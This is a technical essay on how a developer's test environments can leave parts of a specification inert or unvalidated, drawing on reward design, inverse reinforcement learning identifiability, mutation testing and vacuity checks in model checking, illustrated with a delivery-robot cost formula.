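# What a Developer's Test Environments Reveal About the Untested Parts of a Specification

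## What it means for part of a specification to go untested

A specification is a statement of what a system should do. It can be a mathematical function that scores behavior, a logical formula about a circuit, a page of instructions to a language model, or a list of criteria for grading the model's answers. Before releasing the system, its developer tests it in a limited set of situations. Most specifications have several parts, and some parts may make no difference in any of those situations, so the tests pass whether those parts are right or wrong. Researchers in robotics, hardware verification, software testing and language model evaluation have met this problem separately, mostly under different names.

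Reward design can easily leave part of a specification untested. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the developer writes the reward function that determines how much each outcome earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing such functions, describes the usual loop of proposing a reward, training on it, evaluating the behavior, and revising. Most of the functions in those experiments were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tuned the weights. People work in much the same way. All eight research teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms until the learned driving satisfied them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues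 surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom reported designing their latest reward by trial and error. The loop ends when the behavior looks right in the environments the developer used, and a weight that had no effect there keeps whatever value it happened to have.

### A delivery robot and some terms

Suppose a delivery robot always takes the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = steps + g × (grass cells) + w × (wet-floor cells).

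The designer wants the robot to keep off the lawn and sets g = 3. The designer doesn't think of wet floors, so the formula has no term for them, which amounts to w = 0. The designer then tries the robot on one small map, world A. It has a route of 4 steps that crosses one grass cell, for a total of 7, and a clean route of 6 steps, for a total of 6. The robot takes the clean route because its total is lower, and the designer is satisfied.

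The example is a simplified variant of one in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot trains among grass and dirt and later meets lava. The training world has no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior there. We therefore can't infer what the designer wanted from the lack of any mention of lava.

A *component* is a separable part of a specification, here the weight g or the weight w. A component can be missing from the written specification, as w is, and someone has to think of wet floors before anyone can ask whether the tests cover them. A *test environment* is a situation, or a world with its own rules, in which the developer observed the system before deployment. World A is the only one so far. A component is *exercised* if at least one test reaches a situation where it applies. World A exercises g, because one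 of the routes crosses grass, but not w.

A component is *inert* if the developer could change it in any way without altering the behavior or the verdict in any test. In world A, w is inert because neither route has a wet cell, so the formula multiplies w by zero for both. The weight g is not inert, but world A provides little evidence about it. The robot takes the clean route whenever 4 + g exceeds 6, which is true for any g above 2. A component, or a range of its values, is *validated* if the tests would have revealed a wrong choice. World A would have revealed a g below 2, since the robot would have cut across the lawn. But world A gives no reason to prefer a g of 3 to a g of 30, and the difference will matter on a map where the lawn saves ten steps.

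The *validated region* is the set of situations in which the developer observed and accepted the behavior, plus those that a stated argument treats as equivalent. Validation in the previous paragraph applied to the values of a component instead. The region includes a mirror image of world A, because the formula counts cells and ignores left and right, but it doesn't include a map with a puddle on the short route. The same point holds for rewards in general. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains that several reward functions can yield optimal behavior in the training environments while only some of them perform well in new ones.

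So far the specification has been one that the system acts on. Tests also need a specification to check against, and there "inert" means something slightly different. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Specifications* between what a task should accomplish and how to verify the result. The cost formula shapes the robot's route, and an inert weight leaves the *behavior* unchanged. Suppose the designer also keeps a checklist for judging trial runs, with the rule "if a cell is wet, the robot stays out of it." World A has no wet cells, so the second half of the rule could be anything and the *verdict* would still be a pass. In formal verification this is called vacuity, and Ball and Kupferman extend the idea to test suites in *Vacuity in Testing*.

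The two kinds of specification can coincide. Stoica and colleagues give the example of solving x³ − x = 0, where the equation both sets the task and lets anyone check an answer by substitution. This is convenient for an equation but misleading for a reward function. If a designer grades a robot by the same cost formula the robot was given, and that formula has no penalty for puddles, the robot will get a perfect score even when it drives through one.

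### Changing a component and rerunning the tests

The basic check for inertness is simple. Change the component, rerun the tests, and compare the results with the original ones. With w at 10 instead of 0, the two routes in world A still cost 7 and 6. For g, the outcome depends on which change the tester happens to try:

| g | Cost of the grass route | Cost of the clean route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
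| 1 | 5 | 6 | grass |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 3 (as written) | 7 | 6 | clean |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | clean |

The robot crosses the lawn at g = 1, but a tester who tried only g = 5 would see no difference and might conclude that g is inert. A single changed outcome is enough to show that a component matters somewhere in the tests. Showing that a component is inert requires an argument about all its values, like the multiplication by zero for w, because an unchanged outcome covers only the values tried.

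Software testers apply the same check to programs, under the name mutation testing, and have run into the same difficulty with both small and large changes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) emptied whole methods (named blocks of code) in 21 Java projects and reran the tests. In the jsoup project, a standard tool made 69 small changes inside a single method, and the tests caught every one because each change crashed the program. When the researchers deleted the method's entire body, no test failed. Large changes can also mislead. *Mind the Gap* (2023) reports that on well-tested Java files, emptying whole methods made the test suites look more than adequate, while finer changes gave very different scores. A sensible tester tries both small and large changes, and for a numerical weight tries values above and below the original.

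When results vary between runs, a random fluctuation can be mistaken for an effect of the change. To avoid this, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in a follow-up study titled *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, ran the tests ten times by default on each version of the program and compared only the values that stayed the same across all ten runs.

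### Why a component can be inert

According to the 2019 study, a test can catch a change in a program only if the test reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's state, the effect carries through to a point the test can observe, and an assertion (a line that fails the test if a value is wrong) checks it there. Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined 312 deletions that no test had caught, all in code that the tests reached. In 63% of the cases, the deletion altered the program's state, but the effect either disappeared before reaching the test or reached it without any assertion checking it. Parts of a specification become inert for closely related reasons.

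Often the situation never arose, as with wet floors in world A. These gaps tend to be predictable. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, the models tried a null input (a missing object) in 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative number in 23.8%. For true-or-false inputs, the average was above 93%. Human testers have also long favored normal inputs and expected paths.

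A component can also apply in a test but have no effect because another component outweighs it. Suppose a robot can take 10 steps with one wet cell or 6 clean steps. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the wet cell adds a penalty of w, the totals are 10 + w and 6, so no value of w changes the route. (A large enough *bonus* for wet floors would, so in practice "changed in any way" has to mean any way that somebody would seriously consider.) Booth and colleagues found a real case when they asked 30 experts to write rewards for a small grid world, where the agent has to drink before it can eat and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible fed. One participant gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. With food and water in adjacent corners, the higher reward for being fed was enough to make the agent behave correctly. With food and water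 in opposite corners, the trip was no longer worthwhile, and the best policy was to stay hungry. Across all participants, 83% of the rewards were valid in the easier layouts and only 47% in the hardest one.

A component can also go untested because another component duplicates its effect. Suppose the designer adds a second penalty of 3 for entering the garden, and the only grass in world A lies in the garden. The short route now costs 10. Removing either penalty lowers its cost to 7, which is still more than the clean route's 6. Removing both lowers it to 4, and the robot drives over the grass. A tester who deletes one component at a time would wrongly conclude that the designer needs neither penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included a version of this in their experiments, with two sensors that agree about the terrain throughout training but disagree once lava appears.

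Something similar may have happened in an experiment in *Beyond Recall* (2026), on written behavioral specifications that personalize a language model's answers. In 16 cases, the experimenters replaced the sentence that seemed most responsible for an answer with neutral filler of the same length, and five judges scored the result. They found no effect of removing single sentences. They attribute this to several sentences in the specification reinforcing the same patterns, which is plausible, but they did not test it by removing whole groups of related sentences. They also caution that some of the variation in scores came from rerunning the model.

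Finally, the developer may not have measured the outcome that the component affects. Lowering g to 1 sends the robot across the lawn, but the test still passes if the designer records only whether the parcel arrives. In the Java library commons-codec, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a test that called a method on a list of name pairs and never checked the answers. When they added the missing assertion, the first pair turned out to be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more serious case, in which a simulated robot had learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A separate score for the patient's preferences was poor, so anyone who computed it could have found the problem. Watching the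 videos would have been less reliable because contact force is hard to see.

### Code coverage and pass rates

The figures that developers usually consult do not show any of this. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The robot's cost formula fits on one line, and a test in world A executes all of it, including the term w × 0 if the designer has written one, so coverage is complete even though w has no effect on the result. The same thing happens on a larger scale in ordinary software. Of the 28,808 methods that the tests executed in the 2018 study, Vera-Pérez and colleagues could empty 2,540, or 9%, without making any test fail. The share ranged from 1% to 46% between projects. Developers from three projects reviewed a sample of 101 of these methods and thought only 30 were worth the effort of further testing.

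Coverage of the program also differs from coverage of the specification, because the two can divide the same task differently. Ball and Kupferman describe a procedure that should replace every 01 in a string with 21. The input 01101000 exercises every branch of the procedure and produces the correct output. But the function that checks the output has a branch for strings beginning with 001, which this input never reaches. Testing 001 to reach that branch reveals a bug, since the procedure returns the string unchanged.

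Coverage still has some value, but the evidence on how well it predicts bug detection is mixed. Inozemtseva and colleagues found earlier that, for tests written by people, the correlation between coverage and the detection of artificial faults largely disappeared once they controlled for the number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question with more than 100,000 tests from 11 language models and found little sign that the number of tests mattered. Coverage was informative for comparing models when the code they received was correct and the tests were meant to catch future mistakes, but it was unreliable when the code already contained the bug. A forgotten wet-floor term is much closer to the second case, because the mistake is in the specification from the start.

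A high pass rate is even weaker evidence. The robot passes its one test in world A, and if the designer adds 99 more dry maps, it may well pass all 100 while w remains inert. The rate can even include checks that never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that decided whether a software release could go ahead. The gate reported a pass on a run that completed 0 of 2 checks in one group and 6 of 8 in another. A database was not ready, so the affected checks produced no result, and the gate counted violations only among checks that had produced one. This went on for about two weeks. The repair compared the number of completed checks with the number expected and added a third verdict, "unable to determine," which blocks the release. The gate failed on its first run after the repair.

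Even then, Jeon points out, the gate recorded only that the checks had run, not whether each one could detect what it was supposed to detect. One detector that had looked the same as all the others in the gate's reports later turned out to be firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, because of a rounding error in unrelated data.

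## Which reward functions a set of tests cannot tell apart

World A did not fully determine the delivery robot's cost formula. The robot would have taken the same route with any lawn penalty g above 2 and any wet-floor weight w. Trying one weight at a time gets awkward when a reward has many interacting parts. The alternative is to find all the reward functions that would have produced the same behavior in every test.

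Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behavior, usually that of a human expert. A developer's test record provides the same kind of data, because it lists environments and the behavior the developer accepted in each. The results carry over if the intended reward would also have produced that behavior, but they may not if the developer settled for behavior that was merely good enough.

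### Markov decision processes and the zero reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the robot, its position), a set of actions, and transition probabilities τ(s′ | s, a), called the *dynamics*, which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a, s′) scores each transition, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The robot's reward is the negative of its cost.

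In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is typically large, and it always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are equally good under that function.

The robot's formula hides this problem because it fixes the penalty for a step at 1. Suppose the penalty is c instead. The robot takes the clean route in world A if 6c is at most 4c + g, or equivalently if g is at least 2c. Setting both c and g to zero satisfies this condition. So does setting c = −1 and g = 0, which rewards the robot for every step, so it takes the clean route because it is longer.

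Each comparison between routes gives a linear inequality like this one, and the same is true in general. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from Ng and Russell's condition for a policy π to be optimal, which must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state, so the inequality requires the policy's action to lead somewhere at least as valuable as action a would. The reward functions that satisfy it form a region with flat sides. With several tests, the reward functions consistent with all of them are those in the intersection of their regions.

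The zero reward stays in this intersection no matter how many tests the developer runs. Amin and Singh treat it and the choice of units as harmless ambiguities, separate from the ambiguity that a further experiment could resolve. This seems right for a developer, since nobody who builds a delivery robot intends a reward of zero.

### Changes that leave behavior the same

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behavior unchanged. The simplest is *positive scaling*, R′ = kR with k above zero, which is like counting in cents instead of dollars.

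*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to each transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designer gives the robot a bonus of 1 for each step closer to the door and a penalty of 1 for each step away. Both routes in world A start four cells from the door. The short route earns four bonuses. The clean route takes five steps closer and one step away, for the same net bonus of 4. With no discounting, the short route's total rises from −7 to −3 and the clean route's from −6 to −2, so the clean route still wins by 1. In general, the intermediate terms cancel, and every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount. A table of shaped rewards can therefore differ greatly from the original and still encourage the same behavior.

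*Redistribution over next states* changes how much each outcome of an action pays but keeps the expected reward the same:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summing over s′

The reward of an impossible transition can change in any way at all, because its probability is zero.

The broadest class consists of *optimality-preserving* changes. A change belongs to it if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

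E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under R. Here S′ is the random next state and Ψ acts as a new estimate of how good each state is. The best actions have to live up to the estimate, while the others can fall short by any amount. Raising g from 3 to 30 in world A is a change of this kind. It makes the lawn much worse, but the robot was already avoiding it. Scaling, shaping and redistribution all belong to this class as well.

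How much of this ambiguity remains depends on how the system picks its actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system always acts optimally, choosing at random among tied actions, its policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving changes. A *Boltzmann-rational* system sometimes makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage (its value relative to the best action available) and β sets how strongly the system favors better actions. In this case, the only ambiguities left are shaping and redistribution.

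The robot's mistakes help identify its reward function. Suppose its choice of route in world A is a single Boltzmann-rational decision with β = 1. At g = 3, the lawn route's total penalty is 1 higher than the clean route's, and the robot takes the lawn route 27% of the time. At g = 5, the difference is 3, and it does so 5% of the time. Doubling all penalties while keeping g at three times the step penalty gives 12%, so an observer who knows β can also infer the scale of the penalties. Without knowing β, the observer can't distinguish doubled penalties from a doubled β.

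| Change to the reward | Same optimal behavior, same dynamics | Same Boltzmann-rational behavior, β and dynamics fixed | Same optimal behavior under any dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | yes | no | yes |
| Potential shaping | yes | yes | yes |
| Redistribution over next states | yes | yes | no |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | yes | no | no |

A "no" in the table means that the change can alter behavior, though it won't always. The table also assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every state. Test runs show only the states that the system reaches, so they also leave rewards on unreachable transitions undetermined, as with the robot and the wet floor. This holds even for a Boltzmann-rational system, which tries every action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for a closely related model of noisy behavior to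 much more general state spaces. There too, shaping and changes on never-visited transitions account for all the ambiguity.

It is debatable which column fits a trained robot. A deployed robot usually takes the action it has learned is best, which suggests the first column, where the ambiguity is largest. But training can fail to find the optimum, so bad driving in a test may come from a wrong reward or from poor training on a correct one. For human demonstrators, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that all the standard models of how people act on their preferences are too simple, and that inferences based on them can go wrong for that reason alone.

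### When the dynamics change

The last column of the table matters most for deployment. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with probability 0.5 each. One reward function pays 0 for the first outcome and 10 for the second, and another pays 5 for either. Both average 5, and both favor the action over an alternative worth 3. Now suppose that after deployment the first outcome becomes 90% likely. The averages become

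0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.

A system with the first reward switches to the alternative, and a system with the second doesn't. The tests couldn't have revealed this difference. Because the two rewards are redistributions of each other, a Boltzmann-rational system would have behaved the same way in the tests under either one. A system's own estimates of each action's value would also have been the same, since Skalse and colleagues show that redistribution doesn't change them.

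They also prove a stronger result. If the deployment dynamics differ from the test dynamics, then for any chosen value, some reward function matches the true one perfectly in the tests and has that expected value in deployment. In the example, any pair of rewards (x, 10 − x) averages 5 in the tests. In deployment it averages 0.9x + 0.1(10 − x), or 1 + 0.8x. Setting x to −126.25, which makes the other reward 136.25, gives a deployment average of −100.

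The developer can limit the damage by ruling out such extreme rewards. If the developer can argue that every outcome is worth between 0 and 10, and the test average is still 5, then in the worst case one outcome is worth 0 and the other 10. When the likelier outcome has probability p, the action is worth at least 10(1 − p), which beats the alternative for any p below 0.7. This argument shows that a shift from 50% to 60% is safe, but not a shift to 90%. The theorem is a concern mainly for learned rewards, which can take strange values in places nobody has checked. It also requires that the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, and stays the same when the dynamics change, it can't be redistributed between outcomes. The robot's penalty of 1 per step plausibly meets this condition, but a penalty that depends on what the robot collides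 with does not.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a small grid where two rewards, Path and Cliff, share the same optimal route when every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the best route under Cliff runs along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling off a cliff for a penalty of 4. A change in which options the system can reach can also expose a difference between rewards. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system correctly chooses A while it can reach it, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least favorite option.

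### Adding test environments

Adding test environments shrinks the set of reward functions that fit the tests. In world B, the robot can take a 4-step route that crosses one grass cell or a 10-step route that avoids grass. With g = 3, the total penalties are 7 and 10, so the robot crosses the lawn. Suppose the designer watches this and approves. The robot takes the short route whenever 4 + g is less than 10, so its choice implies that g is below 6. Together with world A, this leaves g between 2 and 6. World B also rules out the reward function that rewards walking. With c = −1, world A requires g to be at least −2 and world B requires it to be at most −6, which is impossible. Neither world constrains the weight w.

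Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y along the way. Rearranging the walls shows that y is rewarding, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best single maze of 100 random ones left an error of more than 5 in the reward of some square.

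If the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. The experimenter finds the best and worst states, then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and a gamble between those two. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent reveals how much that state is worth, and a single environment can test many states at once. Amin and Singh concede that such control is unrealistic. Developers usually have a fixed set of environments, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

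Two environments can be enough if the behavior is noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent maximizes its reward plus λ times a bonus for varying its actions, which again leads it to choose better actions more often. They show that for any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

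produces the observed policy π. One environment therefore leaves one free number per state. This fits a simple count. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts. A second environment with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics, or a different discount factor, supplies enough further equations to determine the reward up to an added constant.

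Whether environments are "sufficiently different" was hard to check until Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as a condition on the rank of a matrix (the number of linearly independent columns). For two environments, the rank must be 2n − 1. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a developer who knows the dynamics can check this before running any tests. In a grid of 100 cells, two environments with 40% and 20% random moves met the condition.

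The condition always fails, for any number of environments, if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A bonus for every sunny day changes no decision, because the agent's actions don't affect whether it gets the bonus. This is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather, but the same gap could matter if a garden robot has an unintended reward for wet grass and later gets control of the sprinklers.

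Full identification is more than a developer needs. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition for when every reward that fits two tested environments leads to optimal behavior in a third. Roughly, the condition is that watching an expert in the third environment would add no information about the reward. In a 400-state grid with wind, they could not identify the reward, but expert behavior under four different wind patterns was enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern. A developer can use this kind of argument to extend the validated region.

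Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three given features, they could recover it exactly. The guarantee holds only if the list of features is complete, and the delivery robot's designer would have left out wet floors.

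These results also assume perfect knowledge of the policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption, using an example with two states in which the expert earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In one environment, actions have no effect on where the expert goes, and in the other they have a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, so perfect data would identify the reward. But the opposite of the true reward fits both environments almost perfectly, and it leads to very poor behavior in a third environment where actions do matter. The paper proposes measuring how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each. If the angles are small, some reward changes are nearly undetectable in both environments,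 and ruling them out takes very precise data.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) quantify this by measuring how sensitive the optimal policy is to a small change in the reward's weights in each direction. The higher the sensitivity, the fewer demonstrations are needed to estimate the weights in that direction. If it is zero, no amount of data from that environment helps. More runs in worlds A and B can therefore sharpen an estimate of g if the robot's choices are noisy, but the designer needs a world with a puddle to learn anything about w.

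### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes it is more useful to know how far apart two rewards are than whether they are equivalent. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, since scaling and shaping can change every number without changing the behavior. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

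C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the user picks. Any shaping added to R also appears in the expectation with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mix of transitions, and converts it into a distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Path and Cliff, which look identical in tests on a dry floor, are 0.27 apart.

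A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much the system can lose by optimizing one when the other is correct, even under new dynamics. The bound grows with a constant K. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that an optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If an optimal policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no such K exists and there is no guarantee. A developer who used only the transitions from worlds A and B would get a distance of zero between the robot's formulas with w = 0 and w = 10.

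Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward they designed to expose it. In their maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The Mirage reward equals the true reward almost everywhere, but it gives a higher reward near one remote spot than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured over random movements, lower than the 0.036 of a learned reward that led to near-expert behavior. Over an expert's runs, the distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Yet training on Mirage gave an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. The distance was large (0.397) only when measured over a mixture of expert and random movements, because the agent then often got around the wall and wandered off on the other side.

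Apart from Mirage, the ranking of the rewards barely depended on the coverage distribution, and rewards with a low distance also worked well in a second maze with the wall in a different place. So the method is useful, but an expert's successful runs are a poor choice of coverage, and a record of passed tests tends to consist of such runs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with very broad coverage, the standardizing step queries learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, where they may return inaccurate values. A handwritten formula like the robot's doesn't have this problem.

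*STARC* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that the EPIC bound concerns a kind of loss that is rarely relevant, and that a large EPIC distance doesn't imply that the system could lose much. The STARC distances account for the dynamics and the discount factor. In the version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the calculation replaces each reward with the smallest member of its class of equivalent rewards, rescales the results to the same length, and takes half the distance between them. The resulting distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

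However, a STARC distance holds for only one set of dynamics. The rewards (0, 10) and (5, 5) must be at distance zero when the two outcomes are equally likely, because every policy does equally well under both rewards. When one outcome is 90% likely, the distance is no longer zero. EPIC separates the rewards in both cases if its coverage includes both outcomes. A developer worried about a particular change in deployment could compute the STARC distance between the written reward and a plausible variant twice, once with the test dynamics and once with those expected in deployment. A distance near zero in the tests but large in deployment would indicate a difference that matters and that the tests could not reveal. But someone has to propose the variant first, because the intended reward isn't available for comparison outside of benchmarks.

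## Checking whether a clause affects the test verdict

When the specification is a logical formula instead of a reward function, a program can generate the useful variants. The method comes from *model checking*, in which a program takes a model of a system, such as a circuit design, and either proves that every possible run satisfies a formula or finds a run that violates it.

The usual example is the rule "every request is eventually granted." In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it reads

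G(req → F grant)

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment." An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a run with no requests satisfies the rule. The circuit might be unable to grant anything, and the model checker would still report a pass.

Such vacuous passes used to be common. Ball and Kupferman cite Beer and co-authors, who verified hardware at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. They reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that each vacuous pass revealed a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

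### Replacing a clause with its hardest value

Beer and co-authors defined an irrelevant part of a formula in the same way as an inert component. Nobody can try every possible change to a part, but when it occurs only once in the formula, a single change is enough. The checker counts the negations that apply to the part, replaces it with *false* if the number is even and with *true* if it is odd, and checks the new formula. In either case, no other replacement would make the formula harder to satisfy. Since "req → F grant" is short for "not req, or F grant," req has one negation and grant has none:

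| Part | Replacement | New formula | Meaning of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G(not req): nobody ever sends a request | grants played no role |
| req | true | G(F grant): the grants never stop coming | requests played no role |

Purandare and Somenzi (2002), in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, explain that this works because the logical operators are monotonic, so a formula that passes with the hardest value also passes with every other value. A tester who tries a single new value of the lawn penalty g has no such guarantee.

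The same test works on the designer's checklist, which had the rule "if a cell is wet, the robot stays out of it." Replacing the second half with *false* gives "no cell is wet," which is true in world A, so the pass was vacuous.

The original tool replaced only one part of each formula. Purandare and Somenzi replaced every basic condition in turn and found problems that the narrower check missed. One of their formulas required a floating-point multiplier to produce a valid output from valid inputs. Of the 24 altered versions, 20 still passed. When they investigated why, they found that the model's environment never set the multiplier's start signal and that an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. The output was also always valid, so the condition on the inputs was unnecessary.

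They checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 passed. From these they generated 2,880 harder formulas, of which 547 (19%) also passed. About one in five of the original passes (100 of 470) were vacuous. The narrower check applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and flagged only 34. The thorough version usually took little more time than plain model checking, because the harder formulas share many calculations with the original.

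### Vacuity in a test suite

Model checking covers every run of a system, while a test suite covers only a few. Ball and Kupferman therefore distinguish two kinds of vacuity. In *strong vacuity*, some part of the specification has no effect in any run of the system. More tests won't help, so the developer has to re-examine the system or the specification. In *weak vacuity*, some part has no effect in the runs that the test suite includes, either because of strong vacuity or because a test is missing. The wet-floor rule is only weakly vacuous, since it would have an effect on a map with a puddle.

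The paper works out the check for three settings. When the specification is a temporal formula, the tester makes the replacements described above and evaluates each new formula on every test run. This takes time polynomial in the size of the formula and the tests. If the tester instead replaces all occurrences of a part together, there may be no single hardest value. The paper's method for this case uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

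In the second setting, the specification is a *monitor*, a small state machine that runs alongside the system and gets stuck when a violation occurs. A transition of the monitor is inert if the tests would still pass without it. The tester can find inert transitions by removing transitions one at a time and rerunning the tests, which also takes polynomial time. If the monitor never has a choice between next states, the tester can instead mark each transition as the tests use it, and any transition left unmarked is inert.

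The third setting is ordinary software, where the specification is a function that takes a program's input and output and returns true or false. The tester again marks which branches of this function the tests reach, but aims to cover only those that can lead to "true," because a test that reaches a branch returning "false" has already found a bug.

### The request-acknowledge example

Suppose a circuit has to acknowledge every request immediately or within the next two steps. Ball and Kupferman describe a faulty circuit that passes these three tests:

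| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | req | req, ack | req | – | req, ack | – |
| Test 2 | – | – | req | – | req, ack | req |
| Test 3 | req | – | req, ack | – | | |

Together, the tests take every transition of the circuit, so the suite is complete by the usual measure. The monitor has three states: no request is waiting, a request has waited one step, or a request has waited two. It has ten transitions if we count each combination of signals separately, and the tests take only five of them.

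One of the unused transitions is for an acknowledgment that arrives at the last permitted step without a simultaneous new request. In the table, every acknowledgment coincides with a new request. The circuit can't produce an acknowledgment without one, which makes this a case of strong vacuity. The natural next test is a single request with no further requests after it. The circuit never acknowledges that request, and the monitor gets stuck at step 3.

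Some of the other unused transitions are less informative. One is for an acknowledgment in the same step as the request, and another is for a second request that arrives while the first is still waiting and also gets no immediate answer. The rule allows both behaviors but doesn't require them, so a correct circuit could leave these transitions unused too.

The method's ability to find bugs can also depend on how the checker is written. In another of Ball and Kupferman's examples, a sorting program makes only one pass through a list, swapping neighbors that are out of order. The inputs 4, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 exercise all its branches and come out sorted. The checker confirms that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Suppose the checker also has a separate branch for lists whose first and last elements have traded places. Covering that branch requires an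 input such as 3, 2, 1, which the program returns as 2, 1, 3. Without the extra branch, the two original inputs might cover the whole checker without revealing the bug.

### Errors in the formula itself

A part of a formula can be irrelevant before anyone builds a system. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the example

G(busy → F grant) and G(not busy → F grant)

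which is equivalent to G(F grant), so the signal "busy" has no effect. They call a formula *inherently vacuous* if making one of its parts as hard as possible to satisfy gives an equivalent formula. They also prove that these are exactly the formulas that every system satisfies vacuously, if it satisfies them at all. No test can fix this, so it makes sense to check for it first.

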